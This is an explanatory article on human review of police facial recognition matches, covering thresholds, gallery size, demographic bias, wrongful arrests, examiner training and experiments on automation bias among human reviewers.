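# Human Review of AI-Assisted Police Identification and the Pairing of Security Staff with AI

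## What a facial recognition match is and where people check it

Facial recognition software estimates how alike two faces are. Police use it to suggest who an unknown person might be. The software compares a picture of that person, called the probe image, with a collection of named photographs, called the gallery, and picks out the closest matches. Rules nearly everywhere require somebody to check the suggestion before anyone acts on it. This check is called human review, or human-in-the-loop oversight, and people with quite different training carry out parts of it at several points between the capture of the image and the arrest.

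In one case, a man followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. South Wales Police ran a facial recognition search on CCTV images, some of them from the bus, and arrested Craig Walters within 48 hours, according to *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a factsheet from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. A court jailed him for life. The custody photograph that matched was 14 years old, according to the ministry's longer guide of the same title (2025).

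In a search of this kind, an investigator gathers footage and sends images of the unknown person to a trained operator. The operator submits a probe image, and the system returns a candidate list of gallery photographs, ranked by their likeness to the probe. The operator looks through the list and decides whether any of the faces belongs to the person in the footage. If one seems to, the operator passes it to the investigating officer, who looks at the pictures again, considers the other evidence and decides what to do. So the software only ranked some photographs, and two people, one after the other, judged that the man on the bus and the man in the custody picture were the same. The Home Office chose the Walters case as a success, so it illustrates the procedure but not how often the procedure works.

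### From a face to a score

The software first finds the face in the picture and then converts it into a template, which is a list of numbers. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) tested systems in which a neural network converts a 112-by-112-pixel image of a face into 512 numbers. Developers train the network on pairs of photographs, adjusting its parameters (tens of millions in many systems) so that the templates of one person move closer together and those of different people move further apart. They don't choose what each number represents. After enough training, the network can also compare people who weren't in the training photographs.

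To compare two templates, *a* and *b*, the systems in that study use cosine similarity:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. This number, or a rescaled version of it, is the similarity score. It is easily mistaken for the probability that the two faces belong to one person, but that probability also depends on how many other people could have produced a similar score and on whether the person is in the gallery at all. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) warns that the confidence levels some systems display may not match the true probability either. Scores also cannot be compared across algorithms, so 0.8 may be a strong result on one system and a weak one on another.

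A threshold is the score above which a system reports a possible match. Raising it removes false positives (two different people reported, or judged, to be the same) but also loses some genuine matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures this trade-off for the algorithm that searches the Police National Database, which holds the custody photographs that British forces share. The laboratory searched a gallery of about 180,000 images, with and without the right person in it. At a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm found 91.9% of the people who were in the gallery and reported nobody when the person was absent. At 0.8, it found 99.0% but reported a stranger in 2.7% of the searches for absent people. At 0.7, the figures were 99.8% and 32.6%. The search photographs were of good quality, many of them of actors and extras, and a still from a shop camera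 would do worse.

Those error percentages are shares of searches, whereas the false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. One search can involve millions of comparisons, so nearly every search can produce a false positive even when the false match rate is tiny.

Police can also search without a threshold. The system then returns a fixed number of top candidates, however low their scores, and a person has to sort them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019) treats this as a separate mode called "investigation".

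### Who checks what

Unlocking a phone is one-to-one verification, in which a single comparison tests whether the user is who they in effect claim to be. A police search is one-to-many identification, in which the system has no claimed identity to test and looks for a match among thousands or millions of faces. British police run these searches in three ways.

A retrospective search, like the one in the Walters case, is run after the event, using probe images from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media. British law enforcement bodies make more than 300,000 requests for such searches a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026). The search operator and the investigating officer are both meant to check the result. The operator may have many candidates to review. The National Physical Laboratory assumed lists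 of up to 200 in its test, though it noted that lists in practice may be shorter. In the Michigan search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, the examiner chose the ninth of 243 candidates from a gallery of 49 million photographs, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* by Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026). Some probes are searched against more than one gallery. Staff at London's Metropolitan Police said that they search the force's own system first and use the national database only if that fails, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* (2026).

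American practice varies more. New York's police department has a separate section of face reviewers. Investigators must send their images to this section, which can refuse a poor probe image and reviews the matches before an investigator sees a name. The FBI likewise requires trained examiners to evaluate every search. The Federation of American Scientists notes that investigating officers elsewhere have reportedly run searches themselves without supervision, which removes one of the two checks. The training behind the word "trained" also varies. A facial examiner in the strict sense is a specialist who compares faces feature by feature and reports a reasoned conclusion, while a search operator may have only a login and a course certificate.

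Live facial recognition uses cameras on a van or lamppost to film passers-by and compares each face in real time with a watchlist, a gallery of people the police are seeking. When a score passes the threshold, nearby officers receive the camera still and the watchlist picture side by side. An officer decides whether the two match and whether to approach the person, and must have the usual reasonable grounds before making an arrest. The officer has only one pair of faces to compare, rather than a list of 200, but has to judge it while the person is walking away.

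In officer-initiated searches (British police say "operator-initiated"), an officer photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name, and a phone app searches for the face. Wilding and Dathan (2026) reported in *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* that South Wales and Gwent police already use such an app, and that Merseyside Police put one on 125 officers' phones in a pilot area. The same officer takes the picture, runs the search, reviews the result and acts on it, so no second person checks the match. However, the officer can compare the candidate image with the person in front of them rather than a still image, and can ask questions.

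### What a large gallery does to a search

The expected number of strangers a search reports is the gallery size multiplied by the false match rate. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, puts the Police National Database at over 16.5 million facial records. At a false match rate of one in a million, a setting at which NIST reports results for pairs of mugshots, each search would return about 16 false candidates. At one in 100,000, it would return about 165. If the gallery also held the offender's photograph and the algorithm found it, it would appear among these false candidates. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test gives a larger gallery of about 19 million images, which would raise the two figures to 19 and 190.

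This arithmetic assumes that the system compares the probe with every image and that every comparison has the same false match rate. Neither assumption is quite true. An operator who restricted a search to men, for example, would make fewer comparisons, and the rate varies with the quality of the picture and with the age, sex and ethnicity of the faces. Under the same assumptions, the laboratory's 2.7% chance of reporting a stranger from 180,000 images becomes about 92% with 16.5 million. The real figure would be lower, because false matches are concentrated among certain probes, but it would still be far above 2.7%.

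One in a million is a lax setting for the best current algorithms. On NIST's mugshot tests, the leading system wrongly reported someone from a gallery of 1.6 million in about one search in 300, or roughly one false match in 500 million comparisons. At that rate, searching the whole Police National Database would yield a false candidate only about once in 30 searches. But these tests compared mugshots with mugshots. A poor image lowers the scores of genuine matches, and a strict threshold then rejects them. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) found that, with a threshold set on good images, the system recognised fewer than 2% of the people who were in the gallery once the probe images were badly degraded. An investigator with a blurred still therefore has a strong reason to lower the threshold or do without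 one, which makes false candidates more common again.

The offender may not be in the gallery, and the investigator cannot know this beforehand. If he is absent, every candidate is a false positive. No threshold removes this problem entirely, and a search without one will always rank some face first. That face is the one most like the probe out of everyone in the gallery, so the likeness tends to be closer in larger galleries. Argueta and colleagues took eight men, searched galleries of mugshots that excluded each man's own pictures, and recorded how similar the top-ranked stranger was. The mean similarity was 0.18 with 500 images, 0.25 with 5,000 and 0.41 with 24,000. With so few men, only the difference between the smallest and largest galleries was statistically significant, but the direction agrees with earlier work on the algorithms, and police galleries are hundreds of times larger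 than the largest one tested.

The likeness can be partly an accident of how the algorithm was trained. Pangelinan and colleagues ran the same searches through ten copies of one algorithm that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. With good probes and 12,500 people in the gallery, all ten ranked the same person first when the right person was there, but when he was missing, their top results included more than four different people on average. Bhatta and colleagues suspect that such strangers rank first because of chance similarities in expression, beard or lighting. A reviewer who has only one algorithm's list sees a face that does look like the man in the footage, but can't see that other copies would have disagreed.

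### Scoring the reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and to look less hard for evidence against it. Experiments on reviewers have to separate it from plain difficulty with faces, and for this psychologists use two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person tells same from different. Criterion is which way the person leans when unsure. Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs that a reviewer calls "same", and *F* the share of different-person pairs that the reviewer also calls "same". Then

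sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* turns a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. Suppose one reviewer says "same" to 84% of the same-person pairs and 16% of the others. Sensitivity is about 2 and the criterion is 0, meaning no lean. A colleague with 93% and 31% has the same sensitivity, but a criterion of about −0.5, a lean towards "same". The colleague finds more offenders. Given ten strangers to look at, however, the colleague would wrongly accept about three of them, and the first reviewer between one and two.

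Automation bias could affect either number. A reviewer who trusts the system may lean towards "same", and one who stops looking carefully may lose sensitivity. The reviewer's errors are also not independent of the system's. The Federation of American Scientists points out that algorithms tend to fail on hard cases, where people fail as well, so multiplying the machine's error rate by the reviewer's does not give the error rate of the pair.

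### A lead and not evidence of identity

For these reasons police rules treat a match as a lead. The Home Office *Summary* describes results from the Police National Database as "not evidential", and investigators must always look for corroboration before they act. Under New York's rules, a possible match is an "investigative lead only" and does not establish probable cause, which American police need for an arrest. Corroboration here means evidence that links the person to the offence independently of the face match. A phone record placing the person at the scene would qualify, but a second officer's opinion that the two faces look alike would not, because the search selected the candidate for that resemblance. In several wrongful arrests, investigators had little or no corroboration.

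A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification. Biometric Update reports that roughly a third of the officers in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this.

The security industry also promotes "augmented security", in which AI detects and on-site staff verify, decide and respond. Its advocates make the wider claim that trained guards or officers working with AI in this way do better than either would alone. This claim has to be tested with experiments and field trials.

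## Choosing the image and threshold, then comparing the faces

Human review begins before the search, when someone picks a frame from the footage and decides whether it is good enough to use. Someone else has usually set the threshold long before then. These two choices determine which faces a reviewer sees and how much of each face there is to compare.

### What makes a probe image usable

Specialists measure the resolution of a face by the number of pixels between the pupils. According to guidance from the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), an American body that drafts forensic standards, recognition systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels, and 64 may be enough only in ideal conditions. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) cites that guidance alongside a European CCTV standard with a minimum of 25. A camera can therefore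 meet the CCTV standard and still record faces too small for the software. The faces in the National Physical Laboratory's test had about 200 pixels between the pupils.

Merino and colleagues wanted to find the resolution at which people fail to match faces. They showed 320 pairs of custody photographs of men to 100 untrained students and university employees. One photograph in each pair was sharp. The researchers had shrunk the other until it had 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5 pixels between the pupils, then enlarged it to the same size on the screen, much as an investigator zooms in on a still. Half of the pairs showed the same man. The team deliberately chose hard pairs, using different men whom an algorithm scored as similar and photographs of the same man that it scored as dissimilar. Participants had 15 seconds to judge whether each pair showed the same man, on a five-point scale from "no" to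 "yes".

| Pixels between the pupils | People correct | People's certainty | Algorithm correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Certainty here is an average that counts a plain yes or no as 1, "probably" as 0.5 and "unsure" as 0. It fell by nine points while accuracy fell by thirty, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the image was good enough. Because "unsure" also counted as a wrong answer, someone guessing would have scored somewhat under 50%, so it is hard to tell whether the answers at 10 and 5 pixels were better or worse than guesses.

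The algorithm, a research model named ArcFace, was right about at least 95% of the pairs at sizes down to 10 pixels. At that size, software can therefore produce an answer that an untrained reviewer cannot reliably check. The algorithm's figures probably don't carry over to CCTV, because the researchers shrank clean, front-facing pictures and each trial was a single comparison. Real footage adds blur, awkward angles and poor light. When Pangelinan and colleagues searched galleries with badly degraded probes, they found almost nobody once the threshold was strict.

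Expertise does not make up for poor image quality. In an older experiment that Merino and colleagues summarise, 17 forensic experts compared studio photographs with surveillance images of three qualities. They were right 94% to 99% of the time with the best images and 45% to 54% with the worst. Unlike the students in the newer study, the experts became much less certain as the quality dropped. This caution is probably the more useful skill, since an expert who declines to name anyone does not implicate the wrong person.

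The Williams case in Michigan shows the risk of searching with an image already known to be bad. The footage gave three stills with few pixels on the face, and their quality was assessed as "poor". The police system ran two algorithms, each producing a list of candidates. The analyst chose the ninth candidate on one list, which was Robert Williams's expired driving licence photograph. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery, but that list omitted it, and neither photograph appeared on the other list. The analyst still reported several features that Williams and the man in the still had in common. Because the probe image had so little detail, the disagreement between the lists might have served as a warning.

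Extra faces in an image cause a different kind of error, because the software may compare the wrong one. Even with the National Physical Laboratory's clear photographs, a small face in the background sometimes led to a false match, and the software sometimes failed to find the eyes. The testers checked 28 such results and could mark the eyes by hand before running the search again. Police inspectors have found forces submitting blurred pictures and frames with several faces, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which relays a Guardian report. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that Britain's data protection regulator wants forces to set and follow image quality standards.

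Marking the eyes or cropping out a bystander helps the software locate the face without changing how the camera recorded it. Other edits alter the face itself. Clare Garvie, then at Georgetown Law, reported in 2019 that New York detectives had pasted open eyes or a closed mouth from other people's photographs onto probe images, and had once searched with a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson because a suspect looked like him. If the software finds a likeness in a pasted mouth, that likeness is to someone other than the suspect. The reviewer who later compares the edited probe with a candidate may not know which parts to ignore.

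### The threshold on the Police National Database

When a search of the Police National Database returns people other than the person sought, they come disproportionately from some groups. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who weren't in its gallery, using photographs of 401 volunteers, and counted how often the system returned someone anyway.

| Person in the probe image | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
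|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At 0.8, the rate was 5.5% for Black people as a whole, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. It was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, and 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or more. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at some settings, which matches the figures of 9.9% and 0.1%. The exact ratio means little because white women account for roughly 800 of the searches, so 0.1% is about one false positive. A second would have halved the ratio, but the gap is still far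 too large to be due to chance.

Such an error puts at risk someone whose custody photograph resembles the probe image, not the unknown person in the probe. The person at risk is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the unknown person. How often such errors happen in practice depends on who is in the gallery and whom the police search for. The laboratory's gallery held about 30,000 images of each of the six groups, but a collection built from arrests would not hold equal numbers. If it held fewer Black women, a search for a Black woman would turn up fewer lookalikes.

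The laboratory also reweighted its probe images to match police arrest figures. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.7. White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false candidates. A Black woman's photograph would therefore be far more likely to come up falsely than her group's share of arrests suggests.

A very strict threshold creates a different inequality. At 0.9, the system produced no false positives, but it found 97.9% of the Asian people who were in the gallery, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people.

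Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting too few leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Biometric Update, which draws on a later inspection report, dates both the announcement to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024.

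That drop is hard to interpret. Some of the lost leads were probably real, because many police probes are poor enough to push genuine matches below a strict threshold. On the laboratory's clear photographs, even a threshold of 0.9 kept 92% of the genuine matches, so if police probes were that clear, most of the lost results would have been strangers and the forces would have lost little of value. Only following up those leads could show how many were real, and neither account mentions a follow-up.

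The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office *Summary* reports that the police setting returns over 99% of genuine matches. This suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or below, the only range in which the laboratory found a rate that high. At those thresholds, the system reported a stranger in at least 9.9% of searches for absent Black women. The Home Office relies on human review to catch these errors, but the laboratory expressly excluded that review from its test, so its figures cannot show whether reviewers remove the bias or pass it on.

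The database still uses a 2020 release of Cognitec software that the company has updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The National Physical Laboratory tested the planned replacement on the same photographs in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025). At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on its own scale, the new algorithm found everyone who was in the gallery and reported no strangers, so no group did worse than another. Outside that range the groups differed, and at a threshold of 7,727 the algorithm missed 7.5% of Black people and 2.6% of Asian people. This is a large improvement, but the test used clear pictures and a gallery of 180,000. There may be no error-free range of thresholds for stills from shop cameras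 searched against 19 million images.

Police forces choose their own thresholds for live cameras. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police both use 0.64, and South Wales officers who want a lower threshold must give a full rationale, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

### Comparing the faces feature by feature

People normally take in a face as a whole, which works very well with friends and relatives but much less well with strangers. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, a body of practitioners that writes guidance for the field, favours morphological analysis, in which the examiner compares faces one feature at a time.

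The group's checklist became the basis of a formal guide from ASTM (2018), an international standards organisation. It describes a face at three levels. Components are the large features, such as an ear. Each component has characteristics, such as the shape of the lobe, and each characteristic has descriptors, its finest details. The list makes examiners look at parts of the face they would miss at a glance, and gives a second examiner the same vocabulary for checking the work.

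The examiner usually works in four stages: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. In analysis, the examiner studies the probe by itself and records which features are visible and which may look different because of the light, lens or angle. Ideally, the examiner does this before seeing a candidate, because someone who has just looked at a clear photograph can easily read its details into a blurred one. The examiner then compares the features of the two faces and evaluates whether they could belong to one person, given both the similarities and the differences. Verification is a check by another examiner.

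OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022) sets out the accepted methods. According to a summary by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS), the guide recommends laying one face over the other only as part of a morphological analysis, and it rejects photo-anthropometry, the measuring of facial proportions on photographs, altogether. A turn of the head or a change of lens alters these measurements, even though they look objective.

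How thoroughly a suspect's picture is compared depends on who checks it. OSAC's *Guide for Role Based Training in Facial Comparison* (2022) distinguishes three roles. A facial assessor makes the quickest and least rigorous comparison, for example at a border or with a phone app in the street. A facial reviewer works through the candidate list from a search, usually to produce a lead. A facial examiner carries out the rigorous morphological analysis. The formal training of reviewers and examiners overlaps considerably. In a table of minimum requirements that NIST presented in 2019, the two roles differ only in how well they must know how to present evidence in court.

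The larger difference is time, since a full morphological comparison takes half a day in Denmark, according to Biometric Update's *Danish forensic procedure addresses subjectivity in face biometrics investigations*. At that pace, one examiner would need 100 working days to get through a list of 200 candidates. A reviewer must therefore dismiss most candidates at a glance and can study only the few that remain.

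The Danish examiners state their conclusion on a scale from −3 to +3, where 0 means that the pictures are inconclusive. They follow a double-blind procedure, so the second examiner does not know what the first concluded. British practice for database searches is weaker in this respect, because the investigating officer knows that the operator has already confirmed the match. That knowledge may sway the officer's judgment, as the algorithm's answer can.

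There is less evidence that training works than the number of courses suggests, and OSAC's *Evaluation into the validity of facial comparison training methods* (2023) lists the validity of the training as a question that still needs research. People differ widely in natural ability, even with good photographs, though telling novices to attend to particular features can help them. A 2026 NIST list shows that standards for training reviewers and examiners to competency are still in preparation. Biometric Update reports that nearly two-thirds of the Police National Database users in a Home Office survey could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year.

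### How accurate people are without help

Merino and colleagues review several older experiments in which the accuracy of untrained participants depended heavily on the pictures. On the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 300 people judged 89.9% of the pairs correctly, but the images were clear and front-facing, and the photographs of the same person came from a single session. On the Kent test, which used photographs taken months apart with less control over pose and light, 60 people scored 66%. In two other tests with deliberately difficult pairs, the median scores of untrained people were between 56% and 68%.

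Working in the field does not by itself make people better at comparing faces. In 2015, David White and colleagues gave Australian passport officers candidate lists from the kind of software the officers used every day. The officers did no better than students, who had chosen wrongly more than half the time for adult faces. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

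In 2018, Jonathon Phillips and colleagues compared several groups of people on 20 difficult pairs of face images. They scored each participant by the chance of rating a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect performance gives 1. The median was 0.93 for facial examiners, 0.87 for facial reviewers, 0.83 for super-recognisers (people with an exceptional natural memory for faces) and 0.68 for students. The examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers had up to three months and could use their own tools, so their lead over the students reflects method and time as well as skill. Some people in every group did very well and some examiners did poorly, so a job title is weaker evidence of accuracy than a test of the individual.

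All these results predate the best current algorithms, which have changed the reviewer's task. Older software made mistakes when the lighting was poor or the expression unusual, and a person could often correct them. When a modern algorithm confuses two strangers in good photographs, the two usually do look alike.

### Catching the mistakes of current algorithms

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, measured how often people catch such mistakes. They ran passport-style photographs of about 2,090 people through four commercial algorithms, each of which made roughly 2.2 million comparisons between different people. For each algorithm they calculated four thresholds, with false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. The thresholds marked off three bands of false matches,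 from the loosest, where pairs passed only the first threshold, to the strictest, where pairs failed only the last.

The researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs of strangers from each band. They added the three lowest-scoring pairs that showed the same person on different days and still passed all four thresholds. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm, in random order and with no time limit, on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

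Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the strangers in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest. The rate for the middle band works out at about 10%. They recognised only 67% of the true matches. The paper's discussion mistakenly states at one point that detection of false positives "dropped by more than half" at the strict setting. Detection fell from 91.5% to 79%, while the miss rate more than doubled.

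Sensitivity (*d′*) was 1.81 in the loosest band, 1.70 in the middle and 1.24 in the strictest. By comparison, people score between 1.64 and 1.75 on the revised Glasgow test, for which human judges helped to choose the pairs. The criterion (*c*) also fell, from 0.46 to 0.18, and Edakoth and colleagues take this to mean that reviewers leaned less towards "different" when they saw the closest lookalikes. Both falls can be explained more simply by the strangers looking more alike. The bands were mixed together, so reviewers could not know which one a pair came from, and all three calculations use the same 67% for true matches (*H*). When *H* is fixed, a rise in *F* lowers both *d′* and *c*, so the lower criterion does not require a change in how reviewers decided.

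A stricter threshold still leaves fewer mistakes overall. In a million comparisons between different people, a system with a false match rate of one in 1,000 wrongly reports 1,000 matches. Of these, 900 fall in the loosest band, 90 in the middle and 9 in the strictest, and one scores above all three. The reviewers accept 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band, about 10% in the middle and 21% in the strictest. Nobody tested pairs as close as the last one, so this example assumes that reviewers accept 21% of those too.

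| False match rate at the threshold | Strangers reported | Strangers the reviewer accepts | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 88 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 11 | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 2 | 21% |

Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest cuts wrong acceptances from 88 to 2 and gives the reviewer 990 fewer strangers to check. Loosening the threshold to make the human check look more effective would therefore be a mistake. But the reviewer is more likely to confirm the machine's error for the few strangers whom a strict system does report, with a chance of about one in five instead of one in eleven.

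Police searches probably produce harder pairs than any in the study. When the offender is missing from a gallery of 16.5 million, the top-ranked stranger will typically have a score that only about one in 16 million comparisons would reach. Edakoth and colleagues had 2.2 million comparisons for each algorithm, so only about two pairs scored above the one-in-a-million level, and they left those out. They expect people to do worse on such pairs.

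The photographs were also far better than most probe images, and the volunteers saw no score or suggested answer from the algorithm, which might have swayed them. Both differences make the figures optimistic for police work. But the researchers deliberately used the hardest pairs in each band, so the average false match within a band should be easier to catch than 8.5% or 21% implies, and the wrong acceptances in the table are probably too high. Edakoth and colleagues also think trained examiners would catch more false matches than these untrained volunteers did, but they did not test this.

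The choice of algorithm seemed to matter too. Going by the published sensitivity and criterion figures, reviewers in the strictest band accepted about 17% of the strangers from two of the algorithms, 24% from another and 29% from the last. All four algorithms were about equally accurate by the usual measures. Edakoth and colleagues therefore suggest that buyers test both how many mistakes an algorithm makes and how well people catch them. That seems sensible, but their ranking of the four algorithms is uncertain. Each algorithm supplied three pairs to the band, and some pairs were shared by two algorithms, so one pair of strangers who looked very alike could account for much of the difference. The statistical tests allow for variation among the hundreds of reviewers but not among the pairs.

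The 67% for true matches needs the same caution because it rests on six distinct pairs, all hard. Nine of every 12 pairs showed two different people, which may also have made participants more likely to answer "different". Matches are even rarer in a police candidate list, which contains at most a few pictures of the offender among dozens of other people. A reviewer who rejects the right candidate is unlikely to learn of the mistake, because investigators have no reason to return to someone the reviewer has dismissed.

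## How the algorithm's answer sways the person checking it

The volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment judged pairs of faces without knowing what the software had concluded, but police reviewers know at least part of its conclusion. The software picked the candidates they see, and a score or rank often appears beside each one. Since 2018, psychologists have run experiments on how this information affects people's judgment. Most imitate passport control. Participants see two faces and a label giving the software's answer, then decide whether the pictures show the same person. Some of the labels are wrong, and the researchers count how often participants follow them.

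### The first experiments with labels

The finding that such labels bias people goes back to Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018). They ran three experiments at the University of Kent, each with 30 students and 210 pairs of photographs. Only 15 of the pairs showed different people, to reflect how rare impostors are at borders. The researchers wrote the labels themselves, making 60% of them right, 20% wrong and 20% "unresolved".

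Students in the first experiment were told to ignore the labels. They were still more accurate when the label was right than when it was wrong, at 81% against 72% for same-person pairs and 69% against 61% for different-person pairs. In the second experiment, participants were told to check every pair carefully because most labels, but not all, were right. This is closer to what police rules require of a reviewer, and the gaps were wider, at 85% against 66% for same-person pairs and 70% against 48% for different-person pairs. The difference between the two experiments narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is only weak evidence that a machine's answer sways people more when they check it than when they try to ignore it.

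In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann removed the wrong labels from the first 140 pairs and gave feedback on the first 70, so that the students would learn to trust the system. Wrong labels appeared only among the last 70. Accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one on same-person pairs, and 39 points lower on different-person pairs. The 39-point figure comes from one wrongly labelled different-person pair per student, or 30 answers in all. Even so, the students did significantly worse on wrongly labelled pairs overall than those in the first experiment. A long run of correct answers, which a good system produces, seems to make the next error harder to catch.

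Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how being shown an answer changes a person's judgment. They gave 12 difficult pairs of faces, printed on paper, to 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw no labels. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair and were told that the labels came from either a computer or a human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels were right half the time.

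| Label | Same-person pairs judged "same" | Different-person pairs judged "same" | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

False positives were 8 percentage points more common under a "same" label than under a "different" one. It made no difference whether volunteers were told the label came from a person or a computer, even though 18% of those asked about other people's ability to identify a face distrusted it, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. So a search operator's confirmation may sway a British investigating officer as much as the software's answer would.

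### Four ways a displayed answer changes a judgment

Howard and colleagues explain their result as a shift in criterion, since the criterion moved while sensitivity did not change reliably. The shift was modest, about 0.4 points on a seven-point certainty scale, but enough to turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain" on a difficult pair.

People may also stop looking sooner once they have an answer, which would lower sensitivity. Howard and colleagues reject this explanation, and their data count against a large effect. But their volunteers had 12 pairs, no time limit and worthless labels, so they had little reason to save effort. Somebody who has used an accurate system for months has much more reason to. The direct evidence for a shorter search comes from other fields, so for faces it remains a plausible guess. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance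 in a Face Matching Task*, cite an experiment in which people searched medical X-rays less thoroughly when they had an automated aid and little time.

People also defer more when they are unsure, and in an experiment by Hua and colleagues they did so almost regardless of whether the system was right. The experiment showed 78 difficult pairs to 129 Americans recruited online, each pair for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer and said how confident they were. Then they saw the answer of a simulated system, which was correct on 92.3% of the pairs, and answered again. Those who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's answer on 30% of the pairs when the system was right and on 33% when it was wrong. Those who had been "definitely" sure switched on 6.7% in both cases. These percentages include pairs on which the person and the system already agreed.

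Deferring to the algorithm when in doubt is reasonable, since people's guesses were right only 57% of the time and even their "definite" answers only 74%. But it also means the algorithm has the most influence when the person is least able to check its answer, as is likely with a blurred still from a shop camera.

The fourth influence is how often people expect to meet an error. In a 2014 experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, participants working without an algorithm missed a quarter of the different-person pairs when these made up half of the test, and nearly half of them when they made up a tenth. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), Mueller, Hancock and colleagues gave 110 Londoners 160 pairs, only 16 of which showed different people, and an algorithm that was right about every pair. Participants rated each pair first without the algorithm's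 output and then with it. One group, which saw the output as the labels "match" and "mismatch", leaned increasingly towards "same" over roughly the first 80 pairs, even in the ratings they gave before the label appeared.

Another 111 people judged the same pairs without an algorithm, and they leaned towards "same" about as much as the group with labels did. Much of the lean therefore probably came from the rarity of different-person pairs rather than from the labels. The third Kent experiment fits this explanation, because its students recognised as few as 40% of the different-person pairs as different when the pairs were marked "unresolved", a label that indicated neither answer.

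In police work, the algorithm's answer influences two people. An operator checking a list of 200 candidates sees mostly wrong matches, so experience should teach the operator to expect that a candidate is not the person sought. The investigating officer sees only the candidates the operator passes on, and may stop expecting mistakes if most of them turn out to be right.

### Overruling a machine that is right

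The opposite of automation bias is disuse, psychologists' term for rejecting a reliable machine's correct answer. The same participants often make both errors within a few minutes.

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 Americans online to judge whether pairs of faces showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and another 40 with the help of a simulated face recognition system. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 95% of the time. It was wrong about two of the 40 pairs, one showing the same person and one showing different people. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the system, but participants would have scored 95% if they had always accepted its answer.

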